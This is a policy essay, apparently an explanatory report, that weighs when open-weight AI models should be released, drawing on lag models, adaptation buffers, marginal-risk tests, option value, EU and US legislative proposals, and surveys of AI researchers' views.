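Commey's second proposition generalises the first two rows. If a model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, releasing it adds more expected capability to whichever side would have taken longer to find a substitute. Withholding the weights can therefore delay a hospital for longer than it delays a gang that wants to attack it.

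The result reverses if defenders have the better substitutes. With a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders. The result also depends on how useful the model is to each side. In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10 against 0.95), and multiplying the gains by those numbers gives nearly equal values, about 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders.

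### Why the larger gain for defenders doesn't settle it

The opportunists gain most from a release, and there may be a great many of them. An attacker's access may also do more harm than a defender's access prevents, and no one can recall the weights if the decision turns out badly. For a fixed date, Commey weighs the value of the defenders' gain against the harm from the adversaries' and opportunists' gains, plus a penalty for the release being permanent.

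The case for withholding depends heavily on how much harm opportunists do, even if everyone's wait for access stays the same. If both kinds of attacker do the same harm per percentage point of access, withholding is probably better. The attackers gain 139 points in total and the defenders 50, so release breaks even only if a defender's point does about 2.8 times as much good as an attacker's point does harm. If opportunists are clumsy and do only a tenth as much harm per point, the required ratio falls to about 1, and the choice is roughly even. Neither ratio accounts for the drawback that release is permanent, which would raise both.

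Commey also compares four policies over the long run: hosted access only, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with almost no safeguards. He adds up the benefits and harms of each, discounts later years, and subtracts a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. In his model, harm rises faster than the gap between attackers and defenders, so one large gap is worse than several small ones. He assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards at once, but that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and hinder some legitimate work.

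With Commey's baseline numbers, early access for defenders is best and publication with safeguards is a close second. Hosted access is well behind, and publication with almost no safeguards is worst. But the best period of early access is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum he allowed, and he says nobody should read that figure as a recommendation.

He then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which values he chose to try, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. When he widened the ranges, the share for hosted access rose to 32.3%, almost equal to the share for publication with safeguards.

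Hosted access won 25.3% of the cases where adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% where they were fastest. It won 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. The length of the delay matters, but in this model the amount of opportunistic misuse matters more. The date of AGI is not an input, though it could affect some of the inputs.

Commey chose his numbers to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data. He lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm would come from people who could cause it only after a public release. The paper, a single-author preprint, treats a substitute as either adequate or useless. It also takes the cost of a catastrophe as an input, so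 a reader who thinks a release might kill millions has to include those deaths in the cost.

Commey also assumes that each group's wait is independent of the others', which fits badly with the measured lag. He acknowledges that this assumption rules out events that reach everybody at once, and the release of an equally good open model is such an event. If the open model is released four months after the closed one, adversaries, defenders and opportunists can all download it on the same day. After a year, the original laboratory's decision to withhold would make little difference to anyone who could run the open model, and the opportunists' gain of nearly 100 points would have lasted only those four months. Waits of more than a year make sense for people without the hardware, or for skills in which open models lag much further. For hacking, most of the harm or benefit of withholding a frontier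 model probably comes within about half a year.

### When early access helps defenders

A laboratory can try to make that half-year useful by giving the model to selected defenders first. Commey counts this as a head start only if the defenders have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ per year and the period of early access lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

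μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the adversaries' rate of finding a substitute. The baseline μ of 2.5 means deployment takes a little under five months on average. With λ at 0.95, a year of early access succeeds about 70% of the time and four months about 50%. Unlimited early access would raise the chance to only 72%, because in the remaining cases the adversaries find a substitute before deployment is finished. If deployment takes a year on average, as it might for a water company, four months of early access succeeds only about 25% of the time.

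Getting fixes to users faster can do more good than extending the early access period. A laboratory can extend early access only until someone else publishes an equivalent model, whereas governments and software makers can influence how quickly fixes reach users.

Fixing vulnerabilities can also create danger, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. The trusted defenders who used Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but people stay exposed until they install the fixes.

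The US government has started working on the later part. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks vulnerabilities found with AI, ranks them and passes them to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The announcement gave no figures for repair times, so it is too early to tell whether Gold Eagle has sped up the process.

Commey would tie early access to results such as tested patches and protected systems, not just to a date. That is a better rule than a fixed number of months as long as the laboratory controls the timing, but a rival's release can end the head start before the patches are ready. He also suggests keeping a vetted model on the defenders' own machines for emergencies, or giving identified responders special access to hosted models.

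A developer can also delay publishing the weights without favouring defenders. OpenAI staged GPT-2's release, publishing the largest version's weights 264 days after announcing the model. Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 immediately and published the weights 11 days later. The research firm RedMonk, whose analysis appears in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, finds that these delays are getting longer overall, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety reviews. A commercial delay still gives defenders some time, but it helps them only if they know to use it.

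People disagree about how well defenders would use any delay. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, since a cloud company can copy a new defence across all its servers overnight, but a hospital may need to replace equipment.

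### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes that governments plan around the delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but the capability has not yet spread. If people can clearly see the capability coming, the buffer can begin before any closed model has it, so it may be longer than the open-weight lag.

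Toner argues that the price of training the world's best model keeps rising, but the price of reproducing a given level of ability falls quickly after someone first reaches it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may need only a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. A government might manage to watch the few organisations at the frontier, but to keep a fixed ability away from everyone, such as helping a novice to make smallpox, it has to watch more and more people with less and less success. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a large plot of land was a suspect.

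She criticises Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom she reads as wanting to indefinitely prevent the spread of dangerous models. But they present their agreement on open weights as a way to gain time for defences, so they may disagree with her less than she suggests. She accepts that delaying an open release can be worthwhile, and thinks many people who speak of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two.

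Developers can lengthen the buffer by postponing the date when a capability becomes widely available, for instance by keeping the newest models private for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by recognising a danger earlier, with trials that measure how much a model helps people to make a bioweapon. When Toner wrote, she thought there was already clear warning of models that help novices create known pathogens, so preparations should begin at once. Her examples include training infrastructure operators, screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and stockpiling protective equipment. Much of this work doesn't require AI, so it can proceed without access to the latest model.

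In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. They argue that adaptation becomes more important as more developers can build advanced AI and controlling each of them gets harder.

### The same lag at different speeds

The gap in ability depends on how fast AI is improving as well as on the lag in months. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. A four-month lag is then one doubling, so when the best closed model can do a 16-hour task, the best open one can do an eight-hour task. More generally, if the lag is L months and the doubling time is D months, the best closed model can do tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the best open one can.

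Doubling times are uncertain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated about eight months for hacking tasks, while Mozilla's later calculation for METR's tasks gave 5.5 months for closed models and 3.9 for open ones. If Mozilla's trends continued, open models would catch up within about 11 months. Two fitted curves are weak evidence for that forecast, especially if open developers rely partly on distilling the closed models they would be overtaking.

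Faster progress also reduces the warning that comes before the lag begins. Suppose that experts can recognise a particular danger two doublings before a closed model reaches it, and that an open model follows four months after the closed one. The total time to prepare is then twice the doubling time plus four months:

| Task length doubles every | Closed model's tasks, relative to the open model's | Time from first warning to open release |
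|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times as long | 20 months |
| 4 months | 2 times as long | 12 months |
| 2 months | 4 times as long | 8 months |
| 1 month | 16 times as long | 6 months |

The lag is four months in every row, but defenders have 20 months to prepare in the first and six in the last. In the last row the frontier also doubles four more times while they wait for the open release, so they may face several new threats before they have dealt with the original one. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances in such a world, where misuse, economic disruption and the possible loss of control of superintelligent systems might all come within a few years. The buffer could also disappear without any new release, if someone found a technique that made already released models much better at hacking.

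Fast progress gives defenders one advantage. In the bottom row, people with access to frontier models have a far better model than people with only an open one, which is the situation Kokotajlo counted on to contain terrorists. But this gap helps browser makers, who can send out fixes quickly, much more than it helps power companies.

An AGI timeline can still be a clue about which row to expect. People who expect AGI in 2028 often do so because they think progress is fast, and if so, they should also expect less time to prepare for each new open model. But someone could also expect AGI in 2028 because they think it needs only a little more progress at a moderate pace, or expect it in 2050 and still expect a sudden jump in AI's hacking ability next year. The useful forecasts for deciding whether to release a model that helps hackers are how soon others will match it and how soon the repairs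 will be in place.

Toner's proposal covers only misuse. She is much less hopeful that people could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

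## Can release rules be set without agreeing on timelines?

Regulators may be able to set release rules without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, if a decision about a hacking model depends on how soon rivals will match it and how soon defenders can make repairs. Suppose a company asks two regulators whether it may publish a model's weights, and one expects AGI in 2028 while the other expects it in 2047. If they agree on what the model can do, who could do the same things without it, and what good and harm the release would bring, they should give the same answer unless they value those effects differently. This is because their agreement already covers anything they could infer about this release from the date of AGI.

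The logic is hard to fault, but it is useful only if people who disagree about AGI timelines can agree on the effects of a release. For most models they probably can. If a new open model helps criminals write malware and helps hospitals translate leaflets, most of the effects will appear within a year or two, and people can estimate them without a view on when AGI will arrive.

### Where the date still matters

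Two regulators with different timelines are most likely to disagree about releasing a model that can help build its successors. Suppose both think that publishing it would speed up AI research everywhere by 5%. If AGI was two years away, the release would bring it forward by about five weeks, and if it was 21 years away, by a year. The regulator with the short timeline may still be more alarmed, because five weeks could be much of the time left for final safety tests, while losing one year out of 21 leaves plenty of time.

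People who disagree about timelines can also disagree about whether defenders have enough time to prepare. Defenders can prepare for a single model's dangers whatever the date of AGI, but the same people may have to prepare for AGI too. A health ministry that expects AGI in 2028 may doubt that it can stockpile masks and set up DNA screening while also coping with economic upheaval.

The regulators might also disagree about how long the benefits will last. AGI would presumably make today's open models obsolete, so someone who expects it in 2028 can count only about two years of benefits. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because ordinary competition usually makes a model obsolete sooner than that. For example, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and released its successor in August.

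The original argument still holds despite these exceptions, because in each case the regulators no longer agree on what the release would lead to. But the exceptions show that it is much easier to set a rule without a view on timelines for a model that is good at hacking and poor at AI research than for one that is good at both.

### Counting only the added harm

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the best-known test of marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor starts with a specific threat, such as criminals using a model to write fraudulent emails, and works out how much of that harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences work. The assessor then looks for evidence of how much open models add to the harm, considers how easily people could defend against the extra harm, and states the remaining assumptions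 and uncertainties. Kapoor expects AI to change the economy over decades, but someone who expects AGI next year could follow the same steps.

Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse had mostly covered only some of these steps, which helped explain why experts disagreed. They judged that the open models of the time added little to the risk from people finding software vulnerabilities, but considerably to the risk from fake sexual images of real people. The first judgement would be hard to defend for GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks on a browser. Assessors have to repeat the test as models improve, though this is not a fault in the method.

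The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, used the same idea in its July 2024 report on open weights. It advised the government not to restrict them for the time being, but to collect and evaluate evidence about risks and act if that evidence came to justify restrictions. *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, a Mint opinion article by staff of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, says the NTIA found the marginal risks too small to justify restrictions. It omits the NTIA's statement that the evidence could not rule out a need for restrictions later.

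Monitoring is a reasonable policy for a danger that grows gradually and that officials can still reverse. Model weights are a poor fit for the second condition, because an official who finds a danger in a published model is too late to stop its release. Closed models give some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do, but for hacking that warning is only a few months. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites this short warning as a reason for the United States to develop safer open models of its own.

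OpenAI applied a marginal-risk test to gpt-oss, an open-weight model it published in August 2025. It delayed the release for more safety testing, then fine-tuned the model to do malicious tasks and examined the result. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this standard changes as new models are released, and that OpenAI applied it under its own rules with no outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

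If each new open model is compared only with the last one, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each model is 5% more dangerous than its predecessor, and every developer decides that 5% is too small to matter. After 20 releases, the newest model is about 2.7 times as dangerous as the original, though every release passed the test. A regulator can prevent this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any open model had the ability in question. A fixed baseline is better suited to a rule that binds every developer than to a decision by one company whose rivals still publish.

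OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning partly answers another objection, that tests miss abilities people add after release. A regulator would learn very little from testing only a version that refuses harmful requests. But nobody can test a model with tools that outsiders haven't written yet, and better agent software can make the same weights more capable a year later. A regulator could leave a margin for this. If officials consider a model dangerous once it can complete 16-hour hacking tasks, and they expect new tools to double the length of the tasks it can complete, they should stop open release at eight hours. Setting that margin requires a forecast, but only of how tools will improve over the next year or two.

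### Agreeing in advance

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, proposed in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that developers and governments decide beforehand what they will do if a model acquires a particular ability. In one of his examples, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that ordinary users can't easily get such help from it, and must delay if that protection isn't ready. Users can remove a model's refusals once its weights are published, so for now keeping this commitment would usually mean withholding the weights.

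A rule that restricts the release of a model's weights only if the model has a specified ability suits people who disagree about timelines. Someone who thinks no model will have that ability before 2045 gives up almost nothing by agreeing to the rule, and someone who expects it next year gets a restriction in time. They still have to agree on which ability should count and how to test for it.

Voluntary commitments can be hard for outsiders to verify. Meta had published a safety framework, but according to Özcan and colleagues, it released the weights of Llama 4, its most advanced series at the time, without publishing an assessment of the models against that framework. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Meta had checked if the models met its own condition for release, or what it had found.

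A government could make the commitment binding, but a model may reach the threshold before the law exists, or before anyone has tested whether it does. A short timeline is a good reason to legislate and test quickly. Two legislators with different timelines could support the same bill, but the one who expects AGI in 2028 should prefer a rough version this year to a better one in 2029.

The choice of threshold can also depend on forecasts. Suppose the rule applies to any model that could considerably speed up AI research. One legislator thinks a 1.5-fold speed-up would bring AGI dangerously close, while the other thinks so much research remains that only a tenfold speed-up justifies a restriction. Rules about weapons are easier to agree on because the number of people a virus could kill doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

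### Opening models in steps

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers make each model only as open as they can show is safe. They expect open weights to remain suitable for most systems. When a model exceeds a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, they would let only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with it in a "sandbox", an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which could leave most of the world without access.

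They suggest that government AI safety institutes develop common thresholds and tests to decide which treatment a model gets. A developer might have to present a safety case, a structured argument that uses evidence to support specific claims about a model's safety. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the default-permission proposal in AI Frontiers puts it on the regulator. People can disagree about who should bear this burden for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as how much they trust officials or fear a rare disaster.

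Common standards would end at least some of today's inconsistency. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined set of benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure the same danger. R1 may therefore have been less useful for making weapons, but nobody could tell without a shared test.

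Downloads for approved researchers are the weak point of the plan. A scientist who receives the weights can lose them, sell them or have them stolen, and a single leak makes the model public. A sandbox avoids that but gives researchers less freedom than they want. Writing the standards also takes time. Özcan and colleagues consider formal standard-setting through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization too slow for AI, and propose interim standards.

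Tiered rules can also require companies to publish model weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models passed independent risk evaluations. The institute admits that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones but still safe enough to publish, and it thinks the range between the two may be narrow. Supporters of openness and supporters of caution could both accept this bargain if they trusted the evaluators.

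### What a year's wait is worth

Keeping the choice to publish open can be valuable. Suppose releasing a model yields benefits of 10 a year for two years but causes harm of 200 if the model is dangerous. If the company waits a year, it loses the first year's 10 but learns for certain whether the model is dangerous. It then releases the model for the second year if it is safe and withholds it if it is not.

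Call the probability of danger *p*. The expected value of each choice is:

release now = 20 − 200*p*

wait a year = 10 × (1 − *p*)

Releasing now is better when 20 − 200*p* is greater than 10 − 10*p*, which is true when *p* is below 10/190, or about 5.3%. Never releasing is worth 0.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait a year | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14 | 9.7 | 0 |
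| 8% | 4 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 12% | −4 | 8.8 | 0 |

In the middle row, at 8%, releasing now has a positive expected value, so a company choosing only between releasing now and never releasing would release. Waiting is worth 9.2, which is 5.2 more than releasing now, and that difference is the option value of keeping the decision open.

These formulas don't include the date of AGI. If both regulators put the chance of danger at 4%, both should release the model now, however much they disagree about when AGI will arrive. The one who expects AGI in 2028 might instead put the chance at 8%, perhaps because defenders will be too busy to prepare, and should then wait. If their estimates were 8% and 12%, both should wait. With these payoffs and perfect tests, a disagreement about timelines changes the decision only if it puts their estimates on opposite sides of 5.3% or changes how quickly they expect to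 learn.

The threshold for releasing now depends heavily on how quickly testing can settle the question. If testing took three months, waiting would forgo a benefit of only 2.5, and releasing now would be better only below about 1.4%. If it took the full two years, waiting would gain nothing, so the choice would be between releasing now and never releasing, and releasing now would be better below 10%.

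Poor tests also weaken the case for delay. Suppose a year of testing exposes only half of the dangerous models and passes the rest as safe. Waiting is then never the best choice, because the company should publish at once below 10% and never publish above it. Waiting a year can be best only if the tests expose more than about 53% of dangerous models. Anyone who calls for a delay therefore needs to explain what people will learn during it.

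The example fixes the benefits at two years, which leaves out one way a timeline can matter. If they lasted ten years, the break-even probability would rise to about 9.1%, because waiting a year would still lose 10 in benefits, but a dangerous model would do more good to offset its harm. The example also leaves out rivals. If another company will publish an equally dangerous model in four months, waiting prevents much less than the full harm of 200.

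### The rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union already has binding rules that treat open models differently according to their risk. Under its AI Act, a company that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open licence is exempt from some of the documentation that closed developers must give regulators and customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, as a closed developer must.

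These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to meet them. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code encourages safeguards and clear documentation before release because developers can't easily monitor weights that other people have downloaded. The Act sets no date for AGI, and European regulators can apply it without one.

The most detailed U.S. proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. They would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks before or when they deployed it. The bill defines deployment to include giving others a model to copy or modify, so this requirement covers open weights.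 Releasing weights can also require a new risk assessment under the bill, so a company that had offered a model only as a hosted service might have to assess it again before releasing its weights.

The bill would require developers to assess their systems' abilities, but computing power and money determine who owes which duties. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, is therefore only partly right to describe the bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), only a company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation. A smaller company could publish an equally dangerous model without that assessment.

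The outside assessors would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers help with weapons only if that help isn't publicly available, and it excludes information that people can find in a source "other than a foundation model". This exclusion suggests that the baseline stays fixed when rivals release models, so a company couldn't justify a release by pointing to one of them. But the wording is somewhat unclear, because help from a rival's open model is in one sense publicly available.

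The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. To be of much use, an order would have to come before the weights were released. An official who believed AGI was close might be more willing to call a loss of control "impending", the bill's word, but a final order would still require a written finding about a particular model.

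The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations itself relies on a forecast. Officials could raise it by regulation but not lower it, which makes sense if dangerous models continue to need at least that much computing. If a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ calculations today and better methods halve the requirement every year, a developer could produce it with 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the bill would no longer cover the model. The European Commission can adjust its threshold as technology changes, which is safer when nobody knows how fast methods will improve.

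Neither the bill's definitions nor its official summary includes a date for AGI, but when AGI arrives affects how much good the bill could do. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to adopt the required safety frameworks. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would not have to adopt them until January 2028 at the earliest, which is after the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher.

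Even that start date is optimistic. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. On November 19, Trahan published a revised summary that would let stricter state laws survive, but the full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it must start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form any AI legislation will take. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators have been negotiating a separate bill that would give the government that power.

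The AI Kill Switch Act would also use financial thresholds to determine which systems it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if an operator offers them to others, earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that gave its model away could fall below the revenue threshold, however dangerous the model was.

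The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would encourage release. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) dates its introduction to August 27. Five days later, a House subcommittee passed it and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The bill would require the Commerce Department to promote the use of American open models and to assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including their safeguards and any help they give with weapons. Evans, the bill's sponsor, justifies it by competition with China, and his office's account doesn't mention AGI. It treats danger mainly as a property of foreign models, although users can remove the safeguards from American open models too.

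### Testing closed models and exempting open ones

The White House has made a similar distinction between open and closed models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. According to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials told American companies in a private meeting on August 4 that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt. Xinhua, China's state news agency, cited American press reports that the exemption also covers American open-weight models. Only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would go through the tests, though the government might later review an open model whose abilities had improved sharply.

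The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check whether it mentions AGI. The reported condition for testing is a measured ability, as in Karnofsky's proposal. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a flexible approach and said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. His objection is fair for a law with fixed numbers, but weaker for one that tells an agency to keep its tests up to date.

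The exemption is hard to reconcile with the option-value argument. Since a developer can't recall published weights, testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. Leaving out Chinese companies has a practical justification, since they have little incentive to give unreleased models to the American government. CAISI can still download and test their models after release, as it did with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and warn defenders about what it finds. American developers of open models could submit their weights before publishing them, but the reported framework doesn't call for this.

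## Do AI researchers' timelines predict their views on release?

People with different timelines could agree on release rules, but their timelines may still influence their views on release. Four surveys of AI researchers come close to testing this but can't settle it. One included questions on both subjects for the same respondents but did not report how their answers were related. Each of the other three lacked questions about AGI timelines, model release, or both.

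### A 2019 survey that asked about both

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a September and October 2019 survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people emailed, 524 answered at least some of the questions. One question asked for each person's "view toward publicly sharing the following aspects of research". Respondents rated three items chosen at random from seven, which included results, code, training data and the trained model. The six-point scale ran from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time").

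Of the respondents, 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model, the lowest figure for any item. Most respondents still seem to have favoured sharing models, without wanting to make it compulsory. The average rating for trained models was 3.46, about halfway between encouraging researchers to share and expecting a very strong reason if they don't.

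The respondents were also answering a question about ordinary research, where a published model mainly helps other scientists check and extend the work. OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2 at the time, and the idea that a language model might be too dangerous to publish was new and controversial. Someone who wanted every conference paper to come with its model in 2019 might well think Z.ai should have withheld GLM-5.3. Even in 2019, 59% of respondents agreed that institutions should hold a serious ethical discussion before publishing work that might do harm.

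The same questionnaire asked when human-level AI would arrive, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported those answers separately. It defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast of 289 researchers was a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2060. AI has progressed since then, so this forecast and the views on sharing are both now historical evidence. But they came from one survey, so the survey team must have both answers for some of the same people.

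Neither paper compares respondents' timelines with their views on release. The team promised respondents privacy and won't release individual answers, because the field is small enough that outsiders could identify people from them. It could still publish how many respondents with short timelines, and how many with long ones, wanted researchers to share trained models, as long as no group was very small.

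We might not learn much from the count, though, because only 143 people rated trained models, and some of them probably gave no usable forecast. Even with usable forecasts from all 143, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.23, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one.

### Why separate totals can't show the link

The largest and most recent of the four surveys is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, the researchers emailed nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Most respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source". When asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither.

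Inevitability is a poor stand-in for a timeline, since someone can think AGI is certain to arrive and expect it in 2100. But suppose the survey had asked for a date. The two totals would still leave the link between them almost completely open. In this invented example, 100 researchers answer both questions. In every row, 50 have short timelines and 60 favour releasing advanced models:

| Possible pattern | Short timeline, favours release | Short timeline, opposes release | Long timeline, favours release | Long timeline, opposes release |
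|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines go with opposition | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| No link | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Short timelines go with support | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The two totals are the same in all three cases. From them, a reader could work out only that at least 10 people with short timelines favour release, because 60 people favour it and only 50 have long timelines. Similarly, some of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents must both think that AGI is inevitable and want advanced models to be open-source, since two majorities of the same group have to overlap. That overlap could be a handful of people or half the sample.

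In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, respondents who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to say that developers should build AI as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who didn't think AGI inevitable). The same belief can therefore go with enthusiasm in some people and alarm in others, so it is hard to guess how it relates to openness. The paper doesn't compare belief in inevitability with views on open-source models, though the team collected the answers needed to do so.

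Group averages can mislead in the same way as totals. In the 2019 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave trained models an average rating of 4.04, compared with 3.16 for those who studied in North America. The Asian-educated group also expected human-level AI sooner, with timelines about 40% shorter. Zhang and colleagues report 49% because they treat a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage.

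The pattern compares regions, so it can't show that short timelines make individual researchers more open, which would be the reverse of the usual assumption. Within each region, the people with the shortest timelines could be the most eager to withhold models. Inferring individual beliefs from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy. The regional evidence is also weak. Only 45 people educated in Asia and 34 educated in North America rated trained models, and the difference in timelines is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

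### Who answers, and what they think the question means

*New Survey*, published by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues in June 2023, reported the views of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. The researchers, several of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had invited 92 people they considered knowledgeable about AGI safety and governance. They asked how far each person agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. One statement was that these companies "should not open-source powerful models" unless they could demonstrate that doing so was sufficiently safe.

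The statement ranked 37th out of 50 by average agreement, but experts leaned towards agreement on all 50, and no statement drew disagreement from more than 16.2% of those who answered it. Experts agreed with this one partly because it is easy to accept. A supporter of open weights who thinks today's models are safe can agree with it, and so can someone who thinks no developer will ever be able to demonstrate safety.

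None of the 50 survey statements was about when AGI would arrive. Adding a question about dates wouldn't have helped much, because when nearly everyone agrees with a statement, there is little disagreement for their forecasts to explain. The same experts might have disagreed strongly if Schuett and colleagues had asked whether a particular model's developer should publish it.

Selecting respondents for their interest in AGI can also shift the timelines. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes an earlier survey of several expert groups in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2040, and the groups that focused on AGI gave the earliest dates. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, and people who work on it spend their time with others who think it is close. If a survey recruits most of its short-timeline respondents from safety organisations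 and most of its long-timeline respondents from ordinary university departments, comparing the two groups' views on release will partly mean comparing two professions.

Broad samples are biased too. About 77% of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked at universities or other research organisations. Many academics rely on published weights, so a doctoral student who expects AGI in 2028 may still want open models because she needs one for her thesis. In the 2019 survey, academics rated the sharing of trained models at 3.54 and people in industry rated it at 3.05, although Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the two groups. Most of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents also thought the technology industry had too much influence over AI research priorities, which is another reason to want open models regardless of when AGI arrives.

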